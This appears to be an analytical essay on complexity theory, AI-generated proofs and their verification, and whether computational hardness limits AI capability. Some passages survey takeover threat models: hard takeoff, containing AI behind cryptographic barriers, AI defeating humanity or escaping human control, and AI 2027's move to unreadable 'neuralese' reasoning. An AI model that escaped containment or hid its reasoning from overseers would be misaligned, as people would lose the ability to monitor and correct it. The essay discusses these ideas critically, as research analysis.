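
If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds.

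The same procedure works for networks with thousands of nodes, where the difference may be harder to see than the one between a ring and two triangles. It gives the verifier very strong evidence that the networks are different without revealing what the difference is.

### Checking a count without counting

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the problems a polynomial-time verifier can check through an interactive proof are exactly those in PSPACE. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

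The main idea already works for counting. In the example used for the 3-SAT algorithm, five of the eight choices satisfy both "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". To check the 5 without trying all eight, write the clauses as a formula that equals 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise:

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃).

The prover has to show that this adds up to 5 over the eight choices. In the first round, it sends a formula for the total over x₂ and x₃, leaving x₁ open. The right formula is x₁ + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5. It then replaces x₁ with a random number, such as 4, where the formula gives 6. The prover must now show in the same way that the total is 6 when x₁ is 4, leaving x₂ open, and then repeat the process for x₃.

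| Variable left open | Prover's formula | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ + 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| x₂ | (4 − 3x₂)(x₂ + 1) | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| x₃ | 2x₃ − 4 | −6 | 7 | 10 |

Finally, the verifier puts 4, 2 and 7 into the original formula and gets (−2)(−5) = 10, which matches.

A prover who claimed that the count was 6 would have to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different parabolas at most twice, so the wrong formula almost always gives a wrong value at a random number. The prover must then keep lying to support that value, until the last check exposes the lie. If the verifier picks from a million numbers, the false claim passes with a probability of at most four in a million.

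For 100 variables, the verifier needs only 100 rounds, whereas trying every combination of values would take about 10³⁰ steps. The prover still has to do the enormous calculation, so the theorem helps only with answers that an AI system can compute.

### The PCP theorem and MIP* = RE

An ordinary proof can fail because of one bad line, so a reader can't skip any. The PCP theorem of 1992 (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a somewhat longer form that spreads the effect of every error across the whole text. A checker can then read a few bits at random positions and catch a false claim about half the time. In the best versions, each test reads three bits, so 20 tests read 60 bits, however long the proof is, and miss a false claim about one time in a million.

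A verifier who questions two provers can compare their answers, as detectives do with separated suspects. In 2020, Henry Yuen and four colleagues proved that if the provers can't communicate but share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked, a verifier can check any true claim that a program stops. The theorem is called MIP* = RE, where RE is the class of problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer.

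| Theorem | What a person could check | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | Which player can force a win from a position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size | A prover able to work out the answer |
| PCP theorem | Any formal proof of manageable length | A computer to rewrite the proof |
| MIP* = RE | That a program stops, even after far too many steps to run | Two isolated provers, with more entanglement the longer the program runs |

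The last theorem would let people confirm a supposed hypercomputer's answer only when that answer was "stops". No real pair of machines could share enough entanglement for the very long computations where checking would be most useful.

The results of quantum sampling experiments, such as one in China with 3,050 photons that Aaronson describes, are still hard to check directly. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed that, if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, someone with only an ordinary computer can check a quantum computer's work by asking it questions.

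### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Mathematicians rarely use these protocols. For the AI proofs of 2026, they mostly rely on Lean, which checks every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Lean's logic descends from this definition, and a small program at its core can check each step regardless of what the statements are about.

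A certificate from Lean guarantees that a particular formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to read that statement and every definition it uses, and make sure nobody has added an axiom. As Popular AI points out about the 3-SAT result, even a machine-checked proof needs someone to check its formal statement.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be subtle. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative, and 1 divided by 0 also equals 0. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" looks obviously true but is false for natural numbers in Lean, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. A statement with a mistake like this might be much easier to prove than the intended theorem. But statements and definitions are usually far shorter than proofs, so people can finish checking them.

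Checking is much less certain without a certificate. OpenAI corrected 14 manuscripts the day after its October release, in addition to the three it withdrew, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising AI argument, then reading it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive.

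### Yuen and the missing reason

The graph test needs 20 rounds, and a verifier would save time by running them all at once. But two entangled provers could then coordinate their answers across rounds. In 2016 Yuen proved that the provers' chance of cheating successfully falls at least polynomially as the number of rounds grows. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced an AI proof that it falls exponentially.

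In August, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was said to be a Lean version, but that this didn't help him understand it. He thought he might check all the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it could prove. He spent a frustrating hour questioning ChatGPT. The write-up explained routine matters at length but introduced the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious.

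His account shows that checking a proof can differ greatly from understanding it, even for one of the leading experts on the problem. But it is weak evidence for cognitive closure, because the proof started from his own paper and he suspected that specialists in neighbouring fields already knew its techniques.

### Moshkovitz and the strange code

Dana Moshkovitz got further with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she found so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. OpenAI's Astra model used claims scattered across the paper to work out what the central construction was supposed to achieve.

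That construction is a code that turns a short message into a long string, which someone can test by reading a few entries. Earlier attempts used two standard codes. The Hadamard code lists, for every subset of the message's bits, whether it contains an odd number of 1s. The long code lists the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message.

| Message | Hadamard code | Long code |
|---|---|---|
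| 3 bits | 8 entries | 256 entries |
| 10 bits | 1,024 entries | 2¹⁰²⁴ entries |

The long code passes a "noise test", which checks whether the entries at two nearly identical positions agree. The much shorter Hadamard code normally fails it, because adding one bit to a subset can flip its entry. By the end of October, Moshkovitz was describing the AI's code as "Hadamard with a noise test". Aaronson, her husband, reports that by then she had studied the proof closely with Subhash Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with Astra.

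On 4 November, four weeks after the release, she gave a three-hour public lecture on the limitations of the older codes and how the new one, which is built on a tree, avoids them. She didn't reach the soundness analysis, which shows that the construction never makes an unsolvable problem look solvable. That isn't a sign that the proof is inhuman, because soundness can take hours to explain even in a human proof. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) describes a six-hour lecture on the earlier human proof of a weaker result, nearly all of which was spent on soundness.

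Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three human researchers rushed to release a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Huxiu reports that Minzer and two students had proved a related conjecture, also using a new code, and posted a 95-page paper after three days of writing. They warned on the first page that the paper was mathematically complete but not in the form they would have liked.

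This is good evidence for Deutsch's side, because within a month a leading expert went from seeing "alien craziness" to explaining it to colleagues. It also suggests that much of the difficulty came from bad writing.

### Impagliazzo and the 3-SAT manuscript

Bad writing also made OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm hard to understand. The company asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand it, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis the algorithm refutes. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first manuscript completely unreadable. The team made a clearer version before the release and planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person one in 2027.

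OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Anthropic instead paid Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams to write a digested version of its 3SUM and shortest-paths algorithms before anyone else saw the algorithms.

Impagliazzo found the argument unreadable in a first draft, but within weeks outside researchers were calculating the algorithm's practical limits. His difficulty would have supported McGinn's view if it had persisted after a good rewrite.

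### How fast people can keep up

Mathematicians also seem to have understood other results produced by AI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which would be hard to do without understanding it. When an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, Aaronson believed the proof before he understood it, partly because it had a Lean certificate and partly because other experts had already understood it and written an exposition.

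None of this refutes McGinn, because the systems learned from human mathematics and were answering questions that people had asked. If human minds are closed to some concepts, no question about those concepts would appear on a list of open problems. A long failure to understand something could not refute Deutsch either, because he could always say that people needed more time.

In practice, time may be the limit that matters. If each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release took four experts a month to understand, the whole release would take 124 person-years. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that human attention can't keep up, and that solving problems without understanding them produces "a sterile repository of dead logical artifacts". "Dead" is too strong, because people have already come to understand several of OpenAI's results, but attention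 is scarce. dynomight (2026) argues in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that if doing mathematics includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast any individual can do it, however good AI gets.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, shows how severe the limit could become. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a four-page brief that he had used Claude to settle it. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge held back the 250,000-page AI-generated draft because he considered it "slop". At ten pages an hour, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read it. His description suggests that much of the draft is unnecessary, but nobody yet knows how short a readable proof could be.

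## Does complexity theory limit how capable AI can become?

Some writers think complexity theory limits AI itself, not only what people can understand of it. They argue that acting intelligently means solving hard problems, so even a vastly more powerful machine would do only slightly better than people.

### The diminishing-returns argument

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, made this argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He was answering the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until within days or less the latest is far beyond people. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks such arguments into eight steps before attacking them. In shorter form, the steps are:

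1. Most of the problems that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard classes, such as the NP-complete problems.
2. The cost of solving these problems grows exponentially with their size.
3. A much more powerful AI can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, which stay small over time.
5. Very powerful AI would therefore change little.

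For some problems, the running time doubles with each added variable. A computer that is a million times faster can then handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. When the running time grows more slowly, the same speed-up allows a much larger increase in problem size.

| Cost of a problem of size n | What a millionfold speed-up adds |
|---|---|
| n | Problems a million times as large |
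| n² | Problems a thousand times as large |
| n³ | Problems a hundred times as large |
| 1.31ⁿ, as in the best practical methods for 3-SAT | About 51 more variables |
| 2ⁿ | About 20 more variables |

Adams (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He points out that hardness, unlike "intelligence", has a technical definition, and argues that hard problems limit what any machine can do, however clever it is.

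Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that research faces a "complexity brake", because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that none of these was likely by 2045. Their argument concerns the pace of research, not complexity classes. AI companies have since made rapid progress by training neural networks on data, without first gaining a detailed understanding of the brain.

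### Naam's model of self-improvement

Naam applies diminishing returns to the design of AI. Suppose the work needed to design an AI grows as the square of its intelligence, and a designer's output is proportional to the designer's own intelligence. A team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. This AI can do twice as much work as the team, but under the square law that makes its successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19% and the one after that 9%. Together they multiply the first AI's intelligence by

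2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

so progress levels off at 4.

Gwern objects that this model assumes a fixed amount of computing power, when a capable AI could earn, buy or build more. If computing power doubles with each generation, the same square law gives steady doubling.

| AI generation | Intelligence with fixed computing power | Intelligence if computing power doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|
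| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 16 |
| Eventual limit | 4 | None until the hardware stops doubling |

The doubling can't continue forever, because physics limits the hardware. But Gwern points out that it doesn't have to. The important question is whether the improvement stops near human level or far above it. Even with fixed computing power, Naam's model ends with an AI four times as intelligent, on his scale, as the whole team that built the first one.

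The square law is a guess, which Naam based on the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes a harsher possibility, that designing AI is like chess, where programs need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in strength. If so, intelligence after time T would grow like T log T, and going from 1,000 units of time to 10,000 would multiply it by only about 13. According to the post, nobody knows whether AI design is like chess.

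Naam also points to Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. The time its chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking. This is good evidence against a takeoff within days, but it does little to show that self-improvement soon stops, because ten doublings make a thousandfold improvement.

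### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness describes a problem's worst cases. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mostly concern deterministic methods that must work on every input as the inputs grow without limit. Determinism matters least of these conditions, because theorists expect random choices to save at most a polynomial factor. The requirement to work on every input and the assumption that inputs grow without limit both matter a great deal.

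Sorting shows the difference between worst and typical cases. Quicksort, a popular method, picks one item, splits the rest into those that come before it and those that come after, and sorts each part in the same way. On a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons. If every pick is the smallest item left, it makes about 500 billion.

The gap can be far wider for NP-complete problems. Programs called SAT solvers look for settings of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses. They guess a value, work out what it forces, and record what each contradiction rules out. Take the clauses "not-a or b", "not-a or c" and "not-b or not-c". If the solver guesses that a is true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, which breaks the third, so the solver records that a must be false. In a formula with a million variables, that one fact rules out half of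 the possible settings.

Gwern quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for planning problems translated into such formulas. One problem, about scheduling satellites, had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses, and Rintanen's planner solved it in 14.5 seconds without taking back a guess. Another, about airport traffic, had 1.12 million variables, and the planner showed that no plan of a certain length existed. By comparison, if Lloyd's ultimate laptop blindly tried every combination of values, it could handle only 227 variables in the age of the universe.

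These methods fail on some small formulas. One states that 21 pigeons can each have a hole to themselves when there are only 20 holes. It has 420 variables and is obviously false. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that, with the kind of reasoning basic SAT solvers use, the number of steps needed to refute such a formula grows exponentially with the number of holes. Solvers do well on industrial problems because they can exploit regularities in those problems, though researchers can't fully explain which regularities matter.

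The travelling salesman problem follows the same pattern. Researchers have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points, out of more than 10^386,000 possible ones.

Naam's own example, protein folding, also turned out to be easier in practice than in the worst case. Modelling a protein's atoms exactly is infeasible, and even in simplified models the general problem of finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard. But living things depend on proteins that fold reliably, and these are not worst cases. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on known structures to predict new ones, and has released about 200 million predictions.

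A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* thinks such examples prove too little and that complexity is still "a decent heuristic", especially the complexity of finding an approximate answer in an average case. That seems right. Learning that a problem is NP-complete should make anyone less confident of solving large instances, but it doesn't settle how hard the instances people care about will be.

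### How close approximate answers can get

Many tasks don't need the best answer. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. For some problems, though, complexity theory also limits how closely the best answer can be approximated. The Unique Games theorem of October 2026 made several of these limits firmer. The last column of the table assumes that P and NP differ.

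| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | Can a fast method guarantee more? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a bag with the most valuable items it can carry | Within any chosen percentage of the best | There is no fixed barrier |
| Find the shortest tour of points on a flat map | Within any chosen percentage of the best | There is no fixed barrier |
| Satisfy as many clauses as possible, each with three different variables | 7/8 of the clauses | No, as Johan Håstad proved in 1997 |
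| Split a network in two, with as many links as possible between the halves | 87.8% of the best | No, by the Unique Games theorem |
| Guard every corridor using the fewest junctions | At most twice the fewest | Not by any fixed margin, by the Unique Games theorem |

The first two problems are among the three Adams uses to illustrate hardness, although his version of the tour problem isn't restricted to flat maps. Approximation avoids most of the difficulty in both.

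For the last two, the theorem rules out that workaround, but only as a guarantee for every network. A program may still find a split that is 99% as good as the best on a particular network. The theorem therefore matters most when someone needs a guarantee in advance or an opponent can choose the input.

### Going round a hard problem

Adams hopes that people could contain AI behind barriers that rely on hard computational problems, just as cryptographers protect messages. NP-completeness isn't enough for this, because an NP-complete problem may be hard only in the worst case, and cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. Nobody has proved that such problems exist. Adams wrote in April that serious people were mostly not worried about AI defeating cryptography, but that was before the weaknesses announced in December.

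An attacker may not need to break the mathematics of encryption. Gwern lists other methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as intercepting computers in the post to add hardware, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. Engineers can also make a problem easier by changing it. For example, a warehouse robot that is poor at recognising its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor.

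### When a small lead is enough

The argument also assumes that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards. In a contest, a slightly better solution can decide who wins. Suppose one player wins 55% of single games.

| Games in the match | Chance that the better player wins the match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Gwern makes a similar calculation for chess. The 2016 rating of the program Komodo and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating implied that Komodo would score 94% against him in single games and win 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages also compound, so a 1% gain at each of 100 successive stages multiplies the final result by 2.7.

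Gwern's other example comes from evolution. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Gwern doubts that people are close to 113 times as intelligent, but the difference in intelligence was enough for them to take over the planet. One weakness of the comparison is that elephants have 267 billion neurons and have not taken over the planet. The example shows that gains in intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns, but not that they usually do.

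### A theorem about learning to act like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something stronger, that no practical method can create human-like AI by learning from data. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The difficulty is finding it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, no longer than a given length, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in a given situation, a random guess is right 25% of the time,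 and her program needs to do only slightly better. Her method may even fail to find such a program on most attempts.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to work out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard. The argument then runs as follows:

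1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that always works.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each input as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. A program that is right 60% of the time would get about 600 out of 1,000, whereas guessing would rarely get more than 550.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.
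5. The method has now solved an NP-hard problem quickly. If no fast method can do that, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the argument proves something, but not the claim about people. The examples come from human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer could sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the strange examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then step 2 wouldn't work.

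Cryptography provides such sources. If a cipher is secure, a short program with a secret key can label examples in a way that nobody without the key can predict. The theorem shows that no fast method learns everything a short program can generate, which theorists already believed. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no practical method can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

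He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. If every clause has at most two variables, the problem is easy, because each clause becomes a simple rule. For example, "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. A program can follow chains of such rules quickly.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why that behaviour is hard to learn. It would be a weak argument that the behaviour is hard to learn because people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption with a secret key. Failing to predict messages encrypted with a hidden key is little evidence that an AI lacks human-like intelligence. Guerzhoy claims only that it is an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

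A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds that evolution produced people through a physical process. Guerzhoy argues that if producing people is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an earlier LessWrong post, accepted the second possibility. Only planets where the unlikely event happened would have anyone to wonder about it, so our existence can't show that the event was likely. But Guerzhoy's own objection suggests a third possibility, that evolution's problem may not have been one of the hard cases. Evolution's success also doesn't show that the task takes little computation, since evolution took billions of years.

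Even a repaired theorem would limit how closely AI can imitate people, not how capable it can become. AlphaZero, for example, would fail a test of whether it plays chess like a person, because it plays far better.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram proposed another limit in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by working through every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, acts on a row of 0s and 1s. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. A single 1 grows into

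1, then 111, then 11001, then 1101111,

and the middle column soon looks random. By contrast, Rule 90 makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, anyone can find the value of a cell after a billion steps by comparing two binary numbers of about 30 digits.

Wolfram thinks irreducible processes are common in nature, which would limit how far ahead any intelligence could predict. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations have no large shortcut, but it doesn't show that Rule 30 or the weather is one of them. In 2019 Wolfram was offering a prize for settling whether Rule 30's middle column has a shortcut.

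Even if a process is irreducible, people may also be able to predict the properties they care about. Nobody can follow every molecule in a tyre, but a gauge and a simple formula are enough to predict its pressure. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that grouping cells into blocks and following only the blocks simplifies many systems like Wolfram's, including one that can simulate any Turing machine. A computer that runs faster than the process can also predict it by simulation, as in weather forecasting.

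Chaotic systems are also hard to predict far ahead, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only 20 days. The diminishing-returns argument does apply here. Even then, someone who can't predict a system may be able to steer it. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

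Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that human-level AI is mathematically impossible because intelligence comes from complex systems that no model can capture. They also dismiss rising test scores, saying that many tests are badly built or have leaked into the training data. But leaked answers can't explain how AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before. And people cope with an unpredictable world without an exact model of it, so the lack of such a model can't by itself rule out a machine that does the same.

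### No ceiling near human level

Complexity theory puts firm limits on particular tasks, such as perfect play on ever larger chessboards, but these limits apply to people as well. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, and would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution.

Extra computing power helps least with exhaustive search, and even there people are far from the limit. The table shows how many yes-or-no variables each searcher could cover in 80 years if testing one combination of values takes one operation.

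| Searcher | Settings tested per second | Variables covered in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| A person who never sleeps | 1 | 31 |
| A 1,000-watt machine as efficient as the 2026 memory circuit | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 87 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 199 |

On a problem whose cost grows as n², the 1,000-watt machine could handle inputs 300 million times as large as the person could.

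## Forecasts of new kinds of processing and how to judge them

Complexity theory doesn't limit AI to roughly human ability, so it doesn't rule out forecasts of AI that thinks very differently from people. Many of these forecasts are hard to judge because they don't specify what would be new: a function, an efficiency class, an algorithm, a kind of hardware or an internal representation.

### What forecasters have predicted

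The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects machines to surpass people in more than speed. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), he wrote that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one. He added that machines might also have "superior computational architectures and learning algorithms", which would be harder to predict and perhaps more important.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three ways to exceed human intelligence that Nick Bostrom describes in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what people do, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that chimpanzees can't. Bostrom thinks quality would matter most for problems whose parts all depend on one another,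 so that nobody can solve them piece by piece. Such problems might require new representations.

Bostrom is therefore describing new algorithms and internal representations, not new functions. He even imagines minds with valuable new talents but no more computing power than a human brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, partly because it could use technology they had not anticipated (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses an air conditioner as an example. Thirteenth-century engineers could have studied its complete design without understanding why cold air came out, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then.

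*Resources for Chapter 6*, the book's online supplement, lists an obvious objection, answered in the book, that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. An air conditioner works within those laws, and so did Thompson's tone detector, a small example from computing that used effects chip designers normally ignore. But a device that uses unfamiliar physics doesn't necessarily compute anything new, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify a kind of computation. Their forecast is hard to test because almost any surprise would fit it.

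The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more specific forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used Lloyd's ultimate laptop to discuss how far computers could improve, and estimated that $1,000 would buy 10⁴² calculations a second by about 2080. Lloyd's limit for one kilogram is about 500 million times higher, so physics doesn't rule this out. But the date looks optimistic. A $1,000 graphics card now does roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so performance for the price would have to double every seven months until 2080. It has been doubling about every two years, though Kurzweil expected the doubling to speed up.

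AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, predicts a new internal representation. In it, a fictional company adds "neuralese", a form of latent reasoning, to its models in March 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that real companies hadn't done this because it slows training. In training, a model normally predicts every word of a text at the same time, because it has the whole text in advance. With neuralese, each prediction needs a vector from the previous one, so the model must go through the text in order.

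*AI 2027* predicted that better techniques would make neuralese much more worthwhile by April 2027. It also allowed that companies might instead train models to think in an artificial language, or that models might still be reasoning in mostly faithful English.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also listed obstacles that extra intelligence can't easily overcome: experiments on living things take time, useful data may not exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and customs slow people down. He thought AI would find ways around many of these obstacles, but not the laws of physics.

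| Forecaster | What would be new | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Not specified, but probably algorithms and internal representations | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not specified, but probably hardware | None |
| Kurzweil | Hardware | About 2080 |
| AI 2027 | Internal representation | April 2027 |
| Amodei | No new kind of computation, only faster research | Five to ten years after powerful AI arrives |

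### What sceptics say

A computer scientist argued in Fortune (2023) that even a computer running at the physical speed limit could not solve some problems and would take far too long to solve others. This is a strong objection to forecasts of new functions. It is weaker against forecasts of new algorithms, because the article describes algorithms as written by humans, but AI systems now find their own.

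Adams, writing for Pebblebed, thinks there are "extremely robust theoretical grounds" to doubt that any machine can solve hard problems efficiently. That doubt is fair for some problems, but theorists also relied for decades on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes another sceptic, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who points out how quickly uncertainty builds up in long-range predictions about the world. This uncertainty limits what a superintelligence could foresee, but not how it might process information.

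Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, complains that people now use "A.I." for everything from spam filters to systems that don't exist. He accepts that present AI is real but calls the promised future vaporware. Forecasts of a "new kind of processing" can be just as vague, since the phrase could refer to an odd internal representation or to a hypercomputer. A model that uses an odd internal representation doesn't make a hypercomputer any more likely.

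### A procedure for judging forecasts

The following steps separate these claims:

1. Name the kind of novelty. If the forecast could mean several kinds, judge each one separately.
2. Find the limit that applies to it.
3. Find out what supports that limit. A theorem is final if its assumptions hold, but a hardness hypothesis may be false, and a discovery in physics could refute a physical conjecture.
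4. Choose an observation that would settle the forecast, and a date.
5. Start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust for the evidence in this case.

A theorem rules out the forecast that AI running on ordinary chips will solve the halting problem, so there is no need to estimate its probability. The theorem does not rule out a forecast that AI will correctly predict halting for 99.9% of the programs that engineers write, because it only concerns methods that work on every program.

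Bostrom's prediction of quality superintelligence has no date or test. A testable version could be that by 2035 an AI system will produce a Lean-checked proof that no expert can explain after five years of trying with AI help. The Unique Games proof would not count, because Moshkovitz went from bafflement to explaining it to colleagues in about a month.

### How often new kinds of computation appear

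Since 1936 people have invented many models of computation, and most have turned out to be equivalent to a Turing machine. Some looked more powerful at first. In the 1970s, for example, researchers found fast methods that used random choices to test whether a number is prime, and nobody knew a fast method without randomness until Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002.

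In 1994 Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA to find a route through a network of seven points. Huge numbers of strands formed at the same time, representing different routes. But the amount of DNA needed grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Hartmanis calculated that 200 points would require DNA weighing more than the Earth.

| Kind of novelty | Record since 1936 |
|---|---|
| Function | None |
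| Efficiency class | One, quantum computing, if problems such as factoring are hard for ordinary computers |
| Algorithm | New ones every year |
| Hardware | Several kinds, including neuromorphic and photonic chips |
| Internal representation | New ones whenever people train new kinds of neural network |

One new efficiency class has been found in 90 years, which suggests a chance of roughly one in ten per decade of finding another. People did nearly all the research in that period. If AI did ten times as much and discoveries rose in proportion, the chance would be about two in three per decade. But physics may not allow another class, in which case more research would not find one.

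A more recent record for hardness hypotheses comes from 2026, when AI results settled eleven well-known beliefs about computation and seven turned out to be false. Experts were right more often about the broader questions than about the limits of particular algorithms. Aaronson wrote that most researchers had already doubted the quantum speed-ups that one of the proofs ruled out.

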